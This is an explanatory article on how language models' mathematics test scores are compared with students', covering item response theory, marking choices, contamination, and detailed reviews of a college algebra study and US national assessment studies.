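# How Language Models Compare with Students on Mathematics Tests

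## How a model's test score can be compared with students' scores

Researchers compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with human students by giving both the same mathematics problems. The problems range from school fractions and college algebra to university examinations and olympiads, which are contests for the strongest school-age mathematicians. AI companies use the results to show progress. Test designers are interested because they normally try new questions on hundreds of students, and a model that answered as students do could save some of the expense.

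The strongest models now match the best school-age contestants. In July 2026, systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as did seven of the 666 human contestants, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. It is no longer very interesting to ask whether such systems can keep up with students, but it still matters what a comparison measures and how far it can be trusted. A claim that a model beat the average student depends on which students and problems were chosen, how the answers were marked, and what resources each side had.

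### How a model sits a test

A language model is a neural network. It uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn text into a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set the weights. In pre-training, they feed the network vast amounts of text, from which it learns general patterns. In post-training, they refine it for use, and for mathematics they often reward correct answers that a computer can check.

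To test a model, a researcher sends it a prompt containing the problem and perhaps some instructions. The model draws the next fragment of text according to its probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the response is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely fragment, so repeated runs produce nearly the same response. At temperature 1 it draws from the unadjusted probabilities. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, used temperature 0 to compare eleven models with US school students. Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024), in *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, instead collected 150 responses from each of six models, with all twenty algebra questions in a single prompt.

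A set of 150 responses from one model should be treated as 150 results from a single test taker, not as results from a class of 150. Students in a class have learned and forgotten different things, whereas a model's responses all come from the same weights and differ only because of random sampling. Collecting more responses therefore only makes the estimate of that model's average more precise.

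Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, had eight model configurations each answer fifteen fraction-subtraction questions 536 times, to match an existing set of answers from 536 middle-school students. On a scale where the students' standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is 1, seven of the eight configurations were below 0.45, and one of them was at 0.03. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the students' spread, at 0.96, but it produced only five different patterns of right and wrong answers, compared with the students' 267.

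Some of this uniformity comes from the prompt, since Zhou and colleagues asked for the answers of a typical examinee, which makes the same answers more likely each time. But the prompt can't explain all of it, because Liu and colleagues included only the questions in their prompt and still found standard deviations between 0.29 and 0.58, compared with 0.98 for their students.

To simulate something more like a class, researchers have to add variety to the model's answers. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) prompted models to role-play named pupils of varying proficiency in grades 4, 8 and 12. The share of simulated pupils who got each question right correlated with the real share at 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 respectively, and models that were weaker at mathematics predicted the real shares better. Zhou and colleagues gave each simulated student a list of fraction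 skills mastered and not mastered, which raised the number of Gemini's patterns from five to 133. When a model imitates an average pupil, its score reflects the role as well as its ability, so that score shouldn't be compared with one from a model that was simply solving the problems.

### Which model, and with what settings

A model family is a developer's line of related models, and a generation is one release step within that line. Meta's Llama family, for example, includes the generations Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, each of which comes in several sizes. Llama models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained weights and run them. Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5, are available only through the developer's own service. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but stopped being one long ago.

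Reasoning models work through a problem in a long text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Bengio and colleagues report that a model's results on competition mathematics improve substantially when it has more computing time for this reasoning. A score therefore applies only to a model with particular settings. Some models let the user switch the long reasoning on or off, and Zhou and colleagues count the two modes as separate configurations.

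### Marking the answers

Most large comparisons use final-answer scoring, which checks only whether the final answer is right. It is cheap, and a computer can do it. Zhou and colleagues had a program match each answer against a key, and Srivatsa and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions. In hand grading, a person reads and marks each response. The grader may follow a rubric, a list of the marks each step of a solution earns, and may give partial credit for correct steps in a solution that is incomplete or reaches a wrong answer.

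The choice between marking with a rubric and scoring only the final answer can reverse a result. Suppose a student sets up and solves a five-mark problem correctly but drops a minus sign in the last line. A rubric might award four marks. Final-answer scoring awards none, and gives full marks to another student who guessed the right answer. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on the validity of tests for language models, notes more generally that for many purposes the route to an answer matters as much as the answer. University examiners mark on that principle, so a model's final-answer score and a student's examination mark may not measure the same thing.

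### Percent correct, percentile rank and ability

The simplest method compares the model's percent correct with the mean score of the cohort, the particular group of students in the study. The weakness of this method is that the result depends on which cohort is used. Suppose a model scores 70% on a test. It would be above average in a cohort with a mean of 55% and a standard deviation of 15 points, but below average in a cohort that took the course more recently and has a mean of 78% and a standard deviation of 8 points.

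Percentile rank, the share of the cohort that scores below a given result, depends on the spread of scores as well as the mean. A score of 70% is one standard deviation above the mean in the first invented cohort and one below it in the second, which gives percentile ranks of 84 and 16 if scores in both cohorts follow the bell-shaped normal curve. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 used percentile ranks to compare the model's results on US admissions tests and other examinations with human scores. A percentile rank is easy to read, but it applies to only one cohort, so reaching the 84th percentile among olympiad contestants is a very different achievement from reaching it among all seventeen-year-olds.

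Neither measure copes with a change of test. A score of 70% on hard questions is worth more than 70% on easy ones, and a researcher whose students sat different versions of a paper can't just average the percentages. Item response theory, the standard statistical toolkit of test designers, deals with this by placing solvers and questions on one scale. Its simplest form is the Rasch model, which gives the chance P of a correct answer from the solver's ability and the difficulty of the item (a single test question):

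P = exp(ability − difficulty) / (1 + exp(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half. Only the gap between the two numbers counts, so the zero point of the scale is a matter of convention. Srivatsa and colleagues follow a common one and treat students' abilities as standard normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average student then has ability 0, and the normal curve converts any ability into a percentile rank. For an invented item of difficulty 1:

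| Ability | Chance of a correct answer | Percentile rank |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 16 |
| 0 | 27% | 50 |
| 1 | 50% | 84 |
| 2 | 73% | 98 |

The researcher first estimates the difficulty of each item from the students' answers. Srivatsa and colleagues mention a quick approximation, the natural logarithm of (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of students who got the item right. An item that 27% of students answer correctly has a difficulty of about 1. The researcher then holds the difficulties fixed and finds the ability that best fits the model's right and wrong answers. If a model gets seven items out of ten right and all ten have difficulty 0, the best estimate of its ability is the natural logarithm of 7/3, or about 0.85, which is the 80th percentile. If all ten items had difficulty 1, the same seven correct answers would give an estimate of 1.85, which is the 97th percentile.

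The scale also shows how settings affect a model's result. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 answered the same set of fraction questions under the typical-examinee prompt with its long reasoning on and off. Its average ability was 1.40 with reasoning on and 0.43 with it off, which correspond to the 92nd and 67th percentiles on the normal curve.

These comparisons depend on assumptions that may not hold. The conversion to percentiles assumes that students' scores follow a normal curve, but the scores in Liu and colleagues' study had two peaks, and for a group like that the percentiles can be off by a fair amount. The Rasch formula also doesn't account for guessing. It puts a very weak solver's chance of a correct answer near zero, although anyone who answers a four-option test at random will get about a quarter of the questions right.

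When most test takers score near the maximum, a test gives less information about how they differ, which is called the ceiling effect. Of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 536 attempts at the fraction test, 64.4% were entirely correct. These scores match those of a student who has mastered fraction subtraction, but they don't show how far beyond that student Gemini is. The Rasch model alone can't give a finite ability estimate for a perfect score. Ten right out of ten requires the logarithm of 10/0, which is undefined, so software has to add an assumption about how abilities are spread. Ties at the top also lower the percentile rank of a perfect score. If 40% of a class get full marks, that score has a percentile rank of 60.

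Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, raise a more basic objection. They argue that because test designers calibrate a test on a human population, a language model's score can't count as a measurement of the same human trait until someone has checked that the test works the same way for language models. This property is called measurement invariance. Formally, F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y), where X stands for the answers, ξ for the underlying trait, g for the group and F for the distribution of answers. This means that among solvers with the same level of the trait, the distribution of answers should not depend on whether the solver is a person or a language model. For the Rasch model, the differences in difficulty between items must be the same for both groups. If proofs were easy for a language model and reading graphs was hard, while the reverse was true for students, a single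 ability number would describe the language model badly, however carefully someone estimated it.

This is a good argument against reading a percentile as a measure of mathematical talent in the human sense. It is a weaker argument against the narrower reading that the score records how a model did on these questions compared with these students. Sühr and colleagues grant that comparisons with people can be informative about what models can do.

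### Conditions that differ between the two sides

Even when the questions are identical, a model and a student usually take a test under different conditions. A student may be competing for a university place or answering an online survey for a small payment, so the stakes vary. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, calls for developers to report how much time the human participants had, what resources they could use and how the organisers motivated them, because participants who make little effort set an artificially low baseline. Time limits barely constrain a model that can write pages in a minute. Developers can also connect a model to a calculator, which an exam may forbid.

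Studies often leave out questions with diagrams. Srivatsa and colleagues dropped every question with a picture or a table, along with those that needed a free-form answer, and so compared models with pupils on only part of the original test. The number of attempts can affect the comparison even more. A student submits one set of answers, so a study that reports the best of a model's five attempts gives the model an advantage that students don't have. A model with a 40% chance of solving a problem on each independent try has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in five tries.

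The last difference is that a model may have already seen the problems. Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of a problem as well as exact copies, and lists blog posts, teaching materials and written-up solutions among the sources. Filters that search for matching strings of words can miss all the inexact forms. According to Bengio and colleagues, most developers neither track contamination nor disclose it, so an outside researcher often cannot tell whether a model with a high score solved the problems or remembered the answers. Students also revise from past papers, and some see a near-copy of an old question in the exam. But a student has worked through perhaps a few dozen papers, while a model's training text may include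 the test itself, its answer key and years of online discussion of both.

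## The college algebra study: six models and US undergraduates on the same twenty questions

Liu and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to know whether language models could stand in for students when test designers try out new questions. Human trials are expensive. The main survey of PISA, an international school test, needs between 250 and 750 respondents per question in every country. The researchers compared six models with a group of US undergraduates on the same ability scale. The models are long out of date, but other researchers still use the design. The study's oddest result, that GPT-4 ranked below the older GPT-3.5, is a good case for examining how much such a comparison can establish.

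### The questions, the students and the prompt

All twenty questions came from a single lesson on linear equations in one variable in OpenStax's openly licensed College Algebra textbook. None had a picture, figure or table, because some of the models could only read text. One question asks for the slope-intercept equation of the line with slope 4 through the point (2, 5), and the answer is y = 4x − 3. Another asks for the slope of the line through (2, −1) and (−5, 3), which is −4/7. The last gives the equation 2 − 3/(x + 4) = (x + 2)/(x + 4) and asks for the solution and any excluded values of x. Multiplying both sides by x + 4 gives 2x + 5 = x + 2, so x = −3, and x can't be −4 because the denominators would then be zero. The prompt offered only two answer choices for this question, so a random guess had a 50% chance of being right.

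Liu and colleagues reused students' answers to the twenty textbook questions from an earlier study, *Evaluating ChatGPT-generated Textbook Questions using IRT* (Bhandari, Liu and Pardos, 2023). The answers came from college students on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The earlier study tested 207 people to find out whether ChatGPT could write questions as good as the textbook's. Participants took different versions of the test, with some questions in common. Not every student answered all twenty textbook questions, but at least 99 answered each one.

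The six models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, Google's Gemini-Pro, and Cohere's Command R Plus. Each received the same prompt, which listed the questions from Q1 to Q20. The prompt gave no worked examples and didn't tell the models to act like students, so the scores reflect the models' own attempts. The six models produced 150 responses each, for a total of 18,000 answers. One of the authors, Shreya Bhandari, read each answer and marked it right or wrong.

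### How the students' answers set the scale

Because the students had taken different versions of the test, Liu and colleagues used the Rasch model instead of raw percentages. They first fitted the model to the students' answers alone to estimate each question's difficulty. According to Zhou and colleagues, these difficulties range from about −2 to 2.

Liu and colleagues then held the twenty difficulties fixed and turned to the models. At that point the only unknown for a completed test is the ability of whoever produced it. The best-fitting ability θ is the one at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number, r:

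r = Σ exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

The sum is over the questions, and b is each question's difficulty. Suppose a test has three questions, with difficulties −1, 0 and 1, and a model gets two of them right. At an ability of 0.8, its chances on the three questions are 86%, 69% and 45%, which add up to 2.0, so its estimated ability is 0.8. The equation uses only the number of right answers, so the estimate is the same whichever two the model got right.

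Liu and colleagues' method also estimates how abilities are spread within the group. It starts from a guess at the distribution, calculates how likely each ability level is given each set of answers, revises the distribution to match, and repeats until the estimates stabilize. Assuming instead that the models' abilities were spread like the students' would pull the estimates for a very weak model towards the student average.

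Fixing the difficulties makes the comparison possible. If Liu and colleagues had estimated new difficulties from each model's own answers, each model would have had its own scale and zero point, and even a very weak model could have come out as average.

### Where the models came out

The table gives the mean and standard deviation of ability for each model and for the students. The last column shows the chance of a correct answer on a question of difficulty 0, calculated from the mean with the Rasch formula.

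| Solver | Mean ability | Standard deviation | Chance on a question of difficulty 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 50% |
| Students | 0.00 | 0.98 | 50% |
| Cohere | −0.40 | 0.34 | 40% |
| Gemini | −0.54 | 0.29 | 37% |
| Llama 2 | −1.81 | 0.44 | 14% |

Five of the six models were within about half a student standard deviation of the student average. Llama 2 was far below it, with only about a 55% chance of correctly answering even the easiest questions, which had difficulties near −2. On a question of difficulty 0, Llama 2 had a 14% chance of a correct answer and Llama 3 had a 59% chance. If the students' abilities followed a normal curve, Llama 3 would be at about the 65th percentile and Llama 2 at about the 3rd.

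The students also differed from each other much more than any one model's responses did. The models' standard deviations are small enough that luck alone could explain the variation within each model. By a rough calculation, a solver of constant ability who took the test repeatedly would get ability estimates with a standard deviation of about 0.5, assuming the difficulties are evenly spaced from −2 to 2 and luck affects each answer independently.

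GPT-4, Gemini and Cohere varied even less than this imaginary solver. One likely reason is that each got some questions right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, so chance had less effect on their scores. The comparison is only approximate, since some estimation software pulls individual scores towards the group average, reducing the spread.

### Which questions each model found hard

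In a separate analysis, Liu and colleagues dropped the fixed question difficulties and estimated new ones from each model's responses. They compared these with the question difficulties for students using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was highest for GPT-3.5 at 0.87, followed by GPT-4 at 0.78, Cohere at 0.72, Gemini at 0.61, Llama 3 at 0.32 and Llama 2 at −0.07.

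Llama 3 therefore had the highest average ability, but the order of difficulty of the questions was very different for it than for the students. It must have lost marks on questions that students found fairly easy and made them up on harder ones. This is the failure of measurement invariance that Sühr and colleagues warn about, so the 59% in the table above summarizes Llama 3's performance across the test reasonably well but is a poor prediction for any particular question.

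The students' answers show no sign of this problem. *Evaluating the psychometric properties of ChatGPT-generated questions* (Bhandari, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the earlier study, treats its fifteen textbook questions as measuring a single underlying ability. The questions may measure a single ability in students but not in a language model.

Even GPT-3.5 matched the students only in the order of the questions. The typical gap between the difficulties estimated from its responses and from theirs (the root-mean-square error) was 1.90, which Zhou and colleagues consider large enough to undermine practical use. If the students' difficulties are spread evenly between −2 and 2, assigning every question the average difficulty would produce a smaller error, about 1.2. GPT-3.5's consistency probably explains much of the gap. When a model gets a question right in nearly all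 of 150 responses, the question's estimated Rasch difficulty is extremely low, even if many students get it wrong.

### Mixing models with students

Since no single model resembled a class, Liu and colleagues tried combining them. They matched each of 50 students to the closest model response. Of these matches, 36% came from GPT-3.5, 12% from Gemini, 8% each from Llama 3 and GPT-4, and 6% from Cohere. The paper gives Llama 2's share as 3%, almost certainly a misprint for 30%, since they rank it second and the shares then add up to 100%. A share that large makes sense for the weakest model, because the other five rarely answered like weak students.

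Liu and colleagues then drew new model responses in the same proportions and tested four ways of estimating the difficulties. They compared each set of estimates with the difficulties from the full student data.

| Responses used | Spearman correlation | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 students | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| 50 students and the 50 closest model responses | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 50 students and 50 newly drawn model responses | 0.93 | 0.71 |
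| 100 newly drawn model responses | 0.86 | 1.78 |

Liu and colleagues consider the third option the most effective because it raised the correlation from 0.89 to 0.93. But with only twenty questions, a correlation of 0.89 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.96, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. The error also rose, because the added responses were weaker on average than the students' responses and shifted the estimated difficulty of every question. The 50 students also belong to the full group used as the benchmark, which makes every result that includes them look better than it should.

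The mixture without any students ordered the questions no better than GPT-3.5 alone (0.86 against 0.87), and its error was only slightly smaller. Mixing made the spread of ability more realistic but did little to make the difficulty estimates more accurate. Liu and colleagues suggest using models to weed out unsuitable questions from a large pool, then testing the rest on people.

### Why GPT-4 might have scored below GPT-3.5

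GPT-4's mean ability was 0.27 lower than GPT-3.5's, although GPT-4 was the newer and generally stronger model. With 150 responses from each model, the gap is about five times its standard error, so GPT-3.5 would very probably have the higher mean again if each model answered the same prompt another 150 times.

The students' answers don't explain why GPT-3.5 came out ahead either. Both language models answered the same twenty questions, and under the Rasch model a higher score on those questions means a higher ability. The students' answers determine where zero is on the ability scale and how far apart the models appear, but they have almost no effect on which model ranks higher. The cause must be the questions, the prompt, the models' versions and settings, or the marking.

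If the questions' difficulties are evenly spaced, a gap of 0.27 amounts to about one extra correct answer out of twenty, so a single question that GPT-4 nearly always got wrong and GPT-3.5 nearly always got right would be enough to produce it. For instance, GPT-4 might have written the equation of a line as y − 5 = 4(x − 2), which is correct but isn't in the slope-intercept form the question asks for. Whether that answer was accepted would depend on how strict the marker was. Only one person marked the responses, so there is no second set of marks for checking how much such decisions affected the results. Two of the study's authors have since used the graded responses to test automated graders.

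The prompt may also have affected the scores. A model that has to answer twenty questions at once may write less working for each, and some models may shorten their working more than others. Liu and colleagues tried giving GPT-3.5 the questions one at a time, but they say only that the results were "degenerate" and leave the idea for future work. Researchers have since begun to test models deliberately by putting many problems in one prompt. *REST* (2025) gives reasoning models up to twelve problems at once from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems.

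*Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025), which used a different prompt, makes the reversal look less strange. The study tested five OpenAI models on 110 college algebra problems from a computer tutoring system. The problems were of 22 types, including factoring polynomials and solving logarithmic equations. The prompt included example questions with answers and an instruction to show step-by-step working. GPT-4 checked the final answers against the tutor's, and people then corrected its marking.

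| Model | Correct out of 110 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 107 |
| o1-mini | 101 |
| o1-preview | 94 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85 |
| GPT-4 | 83 |

GPT-3.5 was ahead of GPT-4 again, but a lead of two problems out of 110 is well within chance. These results suggest that the two models were close on routine algebra even when the prompt asked for full working, so the twenty-question prompt is probably not the whole reason that GPT-4 didn't do better. Among the newer models, o1-preview, an early reasoning model, surprisingly solved thirteen fewer problems than GPT-4o. A ranking based on routine exercises can depend on small differences in how models follow instructions and write answers, and it isn't a good guide to which model would do better on hard mathematics.

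Comparing Liu and colleagues' marks for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 question by question would show whether the gap came from one or two questions or from the whole test, but not why GPT-4 lost those marks. To separate the effect of the prompt from a real weakness in algebra, someone would have to rerun the same model versions with one question per prompt, but Liu and colleagues don't say which versions they used.

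### How far to trust the comparison with students

The comparison between the models and the students is less certain than the ranking of the models. The participants on Prolific had no grade at stake, and some may have hurried or guessed. If that lowered their scores by about the same amount on every question, it would raise all six models relative to the students equally. The effect wouldn't have to be large to change the headline result. If the students had scored half a unit higher, as they might in a real examination, every model would have been below the student average.

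Low effort might also help explain why the distribution of students' abilities had two peaks. Students who hurried could form one peak and those who tried could form the other. Or some students might have studied algebra recently while others had forgotten it. The right and wrong answers alone can't distinguish these explanations. Response times might help, but Bhandari and colleagues, who recorded them, used them to compare the ChatGPT questions with the textbook ones. Liu and colleagues treat all the participants alike.

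Two peaks also make the word "average" misleading. If half the students clustered around −0.85 and half around 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each half, the whole cohort would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.98, just like the real one. GPT-4's score of 0.00 would equal the mean, but few students would score near it. Llama 3, at 0.37, would score above almost everyone in the weaker half and below about five-sixths of the stronger half, giving it a percentile rank of 58 instead of 65.

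The twenty questions cover only one lesson, so the study can't show how the models compared with students on the rest of a college algebra course. Gupta and colleagues covered far more of the subject but didn't give their problems to students, so GPT-3.5's 77% on those problems can't be placed on the student scale.

The textbook is freely available online, so the models may also have seen the questions in training. That would have raised their scores, possibly by different amounts for different models. But any such help was limited, since GPT-4 did no better than the average student.

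### Later studies with the same design

Other researchers have also used human data to fix the difficulty of questions and then placed models on the resulting scale. Srivatsa and colleagues used a similar approach with US school tests. Yunting Liu, the first author of the algebra study, also worked on Zhou and colleagues' 2026 study of fraction subtraction, in which the models' spread was again narrow in most cases.

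Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, applied the design outside mathematics, to a survey in which 6,245 Korean adults rated their own digital skills. They used those answers to fix the question difficulties, and had an open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, answer as 1,300 invented people who matched the population in age, education, region and sex. Although the model imitated a different person each time, the standard deviation of its answers was only 62% of the human one for computer skills and 73% for mobile devices.

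The missing answers were mostly at the bottom of the scale. Among people aged 60 or over with no more than primary education, 86.3% gave themselves the lowest rating on every computer question, while none of the invented people did. Most models in the algebra study also failed to reproduce the weakest students. Llama 2 could reproduce them only because it was so bad at algebra.

Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) tested 18 models on multiple-choice questions in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* Song and Hong report that the models put too much probability on their preferred answers, and that adjusting the temperature only partly corrected this. Across these studies, the narrow spread has been much more consistent than any ranking of models.

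### How newer models do on comparable algebra

The average scores from the algebra study are now only of historical interest. GPT-4o, released in 2024, already solved 97% of Gupta and colleagues' problems. Small models have also caught up. Acquaye and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B, a 2025 open-weight model with about four billion weights, answered 93% of 631 multiple-choice questions correctly. The questions came from US national mathematics tests for grades 4, 8 and 12, so they include some algebra close to the level of the OpenStax lesson.

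Expectations have risen too. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which proposes a checklist of human-level abilities for AI, classes algebra at the level of the SAT, the US college admissions test, as rudimentary and requires a model to handle competition problems to count as proficient. One example is to find the digit sum of the smallest possible b in a geometric sequence of integers that begins a, 720, b, with a < 720 < b. Current models can solve such problems. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude families all solved four algebra problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Mathematics Competitions, a series of contests for school students.

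The twenty OpenStax questions would show very little about how such models differ. A model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, would get all twenty right in 54% of its attempts, so its scores would be too close to the maximum to show how far above the students it was.

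## National and international school tests with published student results

Governments test large numbers of school students in mathematics, and many publish old questions together with the results, so researchers don't have to recruit students themselves. They can give the questions to a model, mark its answers against the official key, and compare its share of correct answers with the students'. The students who take these tests are also a much better comparison group than the paid volunteers in the college algebra study, because national tests use representative samples and a big entrance exam draws most of the people who want a university place.

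The method's limits come from what the testing agencies publish. For each released question, the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) gives the percentage of students who chose each option or left the question blank. These figures show how hard each question was but not which answers came from the same student, so a researcher who picks 100 released questions can't look up how widely students' total scores on them would vary.

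### GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the US national assessment

NAEP tests samples of US students in grades 4, 8 and 12 (roughly ages 9, 13 and 17). Wei (2024), in *Evaluating chatGPT-4 and chatGPT-4o*, gave 97 NAEP mathematics questions to two OpenAI models through the ChatGPT website. Sixty questions came from the 2022 tests for grades 4 and 8. The other 37, for grade 12, came from 2009 and 2013, so some of the students in the comparison had left school about fifteen years before OpenAI released GPT-4o. Wei prompted each model to imagine being one of the top mathematics students in a test and to explain its reasoning.

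| Questions | Students | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 97 | 42% | 70% | 76% |
| Grade 4 | 50% | 73% | 83% |
| Grade 8 | 39% | 77% | 80% |
| Grade 12 | 38% | 62% | 68% |
| Algebra | 40% | 79% | 92% |
| Numbers and arithmetic | 47% | 87% | 91% |
| Data, statistics and probability | 37% | 65% | 71% |
| Measurement | 48% | 56% | 56% |
| Geometry | 36% | 53% | 59% |
| Multiple choice | 50% | 61% | 61% |
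| Other selected response, such as true or false | 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Short written answer | 28% | 71% | 79% |
| Extended written answer | 12% | 71% | 71% |
| Easy | 73% | 82% | 86% |
| Medium | 45% | 75% | 86% |
| Hard | 18% | 59% | 63% |

Both models beat the average student in every row, with the largest leads on the questions that students found hardest. GPT-4o led by 13 points on easy questions and by 45 on hard ones. Low student effort may explain part of the gap on extended written answers, which only 12% of students got right. NAEP results don't count towards anyone's grades, so students may be tempted to skip a question that needs a paragraph of explanation.

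The evidence that GPT-4o outperforms GPT-4 is much weaker than the evidence that the models outperform the students. GPT-4o answered 74 questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 68, with GPT-4o ahead by three questions in grade 4, one in grade 8 and two in grade 12. Wei found that the difference was not statistically significant.

Wei fitted a logistic regression to separate the effects of topic, difficulty and question type, adding up each feature's effect on the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The model estimates that GPT-4 has a 95% chance of correctly answering an easy grade 12 algebra question that requires an extended written answer. The chance falls to 77% if the question is about geometry instead, and to 43% if it is also hard. Measurement questions lowered the odds almost as much as geometry questions. These percentages are imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for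 the first is about 72% to 99%, but the weakness in geometry and measurement is too large to attribute to chance.

A comparison of averages doesn't show where the models would rank among students. If all the questions in a grade were equally difficult and students' abilities followed a standard normal curve, GPT-4o would rank roughly at the 94th percentile in grade 4, the 97th in grade 8 and the 91st in grade 12. Allowing for the actual variation in difficulty would raise these ranks.

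### Percentile ranks on text-only questions

Srivatsa and colleagues did this calculation properly, using the Rasch model and a larger set of NAEP questions. They kept 249 multiple-choice mathematics questions that needed no picture or table (82 from grade 4, 106 from grade 8 and 61 from grade 12). Two of their eleven models, SocraticLM and Google's LearnLM, had extra training for teaching. The table gives each model's percentile rank among the students of each grade when the prompt contained only the question.

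| Model | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 99.8 | 99.7 | 98.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 99.8 | 98.5 | 97.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 96.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6 | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| SocraticLM | 99.3 | 99.7 | 97.0 |
| o3-mini | 98.9 | 98.5 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.8 | 85.2 | 79.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.0 | 70.8 | 79.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 85.5 | 23.9 | 42.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 63.7 | 52.6 | 48.6 |
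| Mistral-7B | 63.7 | 43.5 | 63.7 |
| Random guessing | 6.1 | 1.4 | 6.7 |

Six of the eleven models ranked above the 95th percentile in every grade. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, is an open-weight model that Srivatsa and colleagues ran on a single graphics processor. Its tiny lead over OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini means little because a few wrong answers decide the order near the top of the scale. The models closest to the average student were older and weaker.

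Most models rank lower in grade 12 than in grade 4. NAEP reports how students do on questions for their own grade only, so each grade has its own scale, with its own average student at zero. A model with a fixed level of ability should rank lower as the students it is compared with get older and better, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the grade 12 questions were harder for the models in absolute terms.

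Llama 2 70B's drop from the 86th percentile in grade 4 to the 24th in grade 8 is harder to explain. Its estimated ability fell by almost 1.8 units, whereas chance would typically move an estimate based on around a hundred questions by only 0.2 or 0.3. The model may have struggled with particular grade 8 topics, or it may have worded its answers in a way that led the researchers' follow-up prompt to extract the wrong option.

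The high ranks also depend on leaving out questions with figures. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worst in geometry and measurement, where questions often include a figure, so a text-only selection probably favours the models. LearnLM's 99th percentile rank among grade 12 students comes from the text-only NAEP questions, the part of the test that suits a language model best.

### Estimating difficulty from the share of students who were right

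The accuracy of a percentile from the Rasch model depends on the accuracy of the question difficulties used to compute it. Srivatsa and colleagues mention a quick approximation of difficulty, ln((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of correct answers. This would be exact if every student had an ability of 0, but in a real cohort p is an average over students with different chances of success.

Averaging students' chances of success before taking the logarithm makes hard items look easier than they are and easy items look harder. Suppose half of a class has ability −1 and half has ability 1, and an item has a true difficulty of 2. The weaker students have a 5% chance of answering correctly and the stronger ones a 27% chance, so about 16% of the class succeeds. The formula converts 16% to a difficulty of 1.67. A student of average ability has a 12% chance, which the formula converts to the true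 difficulty of 2.

On a hard item, the class average is higher than the average student's chance of answering correctly, because weaker students, whose chances are close to zero, lower the average only slightly, while stronger students raise it a lot. On an easy item the reverse happens, and a true difficulty of −2 comes out as −1.67. If the students' abilities follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, the formula shrinks difficulties by about 15%, so 1 becomes 0.84 and 2 becomes 1.69.

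This compression keeps the items in the same order of difficulty, but on a test with both easy and hard items it pulls a strong model's rank towards the middle. For example, if half of the items have a difficulty of 2 and half −2, a model that gets 70% of them right has an ability of 1.70 (96th percentile) using the true difficulties, but 1.46 (93rd percentile) using the compressed ones. Researchers can avoid the problem by assuming from the start that student ability follows a normal curve, then finding the difficulty at which students' average chance of answering an item correctly equals the published share who did.

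An error of this size doesn't undermine the finding that strong models outscore most students. It matters more to a test designer who wants to know how difficult the questions are or to find a model that performs like an average student.

### Asking a model to answer like an average student

Srivatsa and colleagues wanted a model that could stand in for pupils when designers try out questions or tutoring software. The strong models scored far too high, so the researchers told them to act as an average student in grade 4, 8 or 12. They wrote three versions of this instruction. In the shortest, they only named the role. In a longer one, they asked for reasoning and mistakes typical of the grade. In the most detailed, they told the model to decide whether an average student would probably get the question right, then to answer correctly if so and give the most likely wrong answer if not.

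The results were erratic. GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped close to the target of the 50th percentile in grade 4 (from the 89th to the 45th) and grade 12 (from the 80th to the 46th), but in grade 8 it fell from the 71st to the 12th. Qwen2.5-7B fell too far in every grade, from above the 96th percentile to between the 18th and 31st. Even with the instruction, o3-mini scored above the 98th percentile in every grade. The average distance from the 50th percentile shrank from 40.5 points to 27.5 in grade 4, but only from 35.0 to 30.2 in grade 8 and from 32.9 to 28.8 in grade 12. LearnLM and SocraticLM, which were trained for teaching, came no closer to the average student than general models did.

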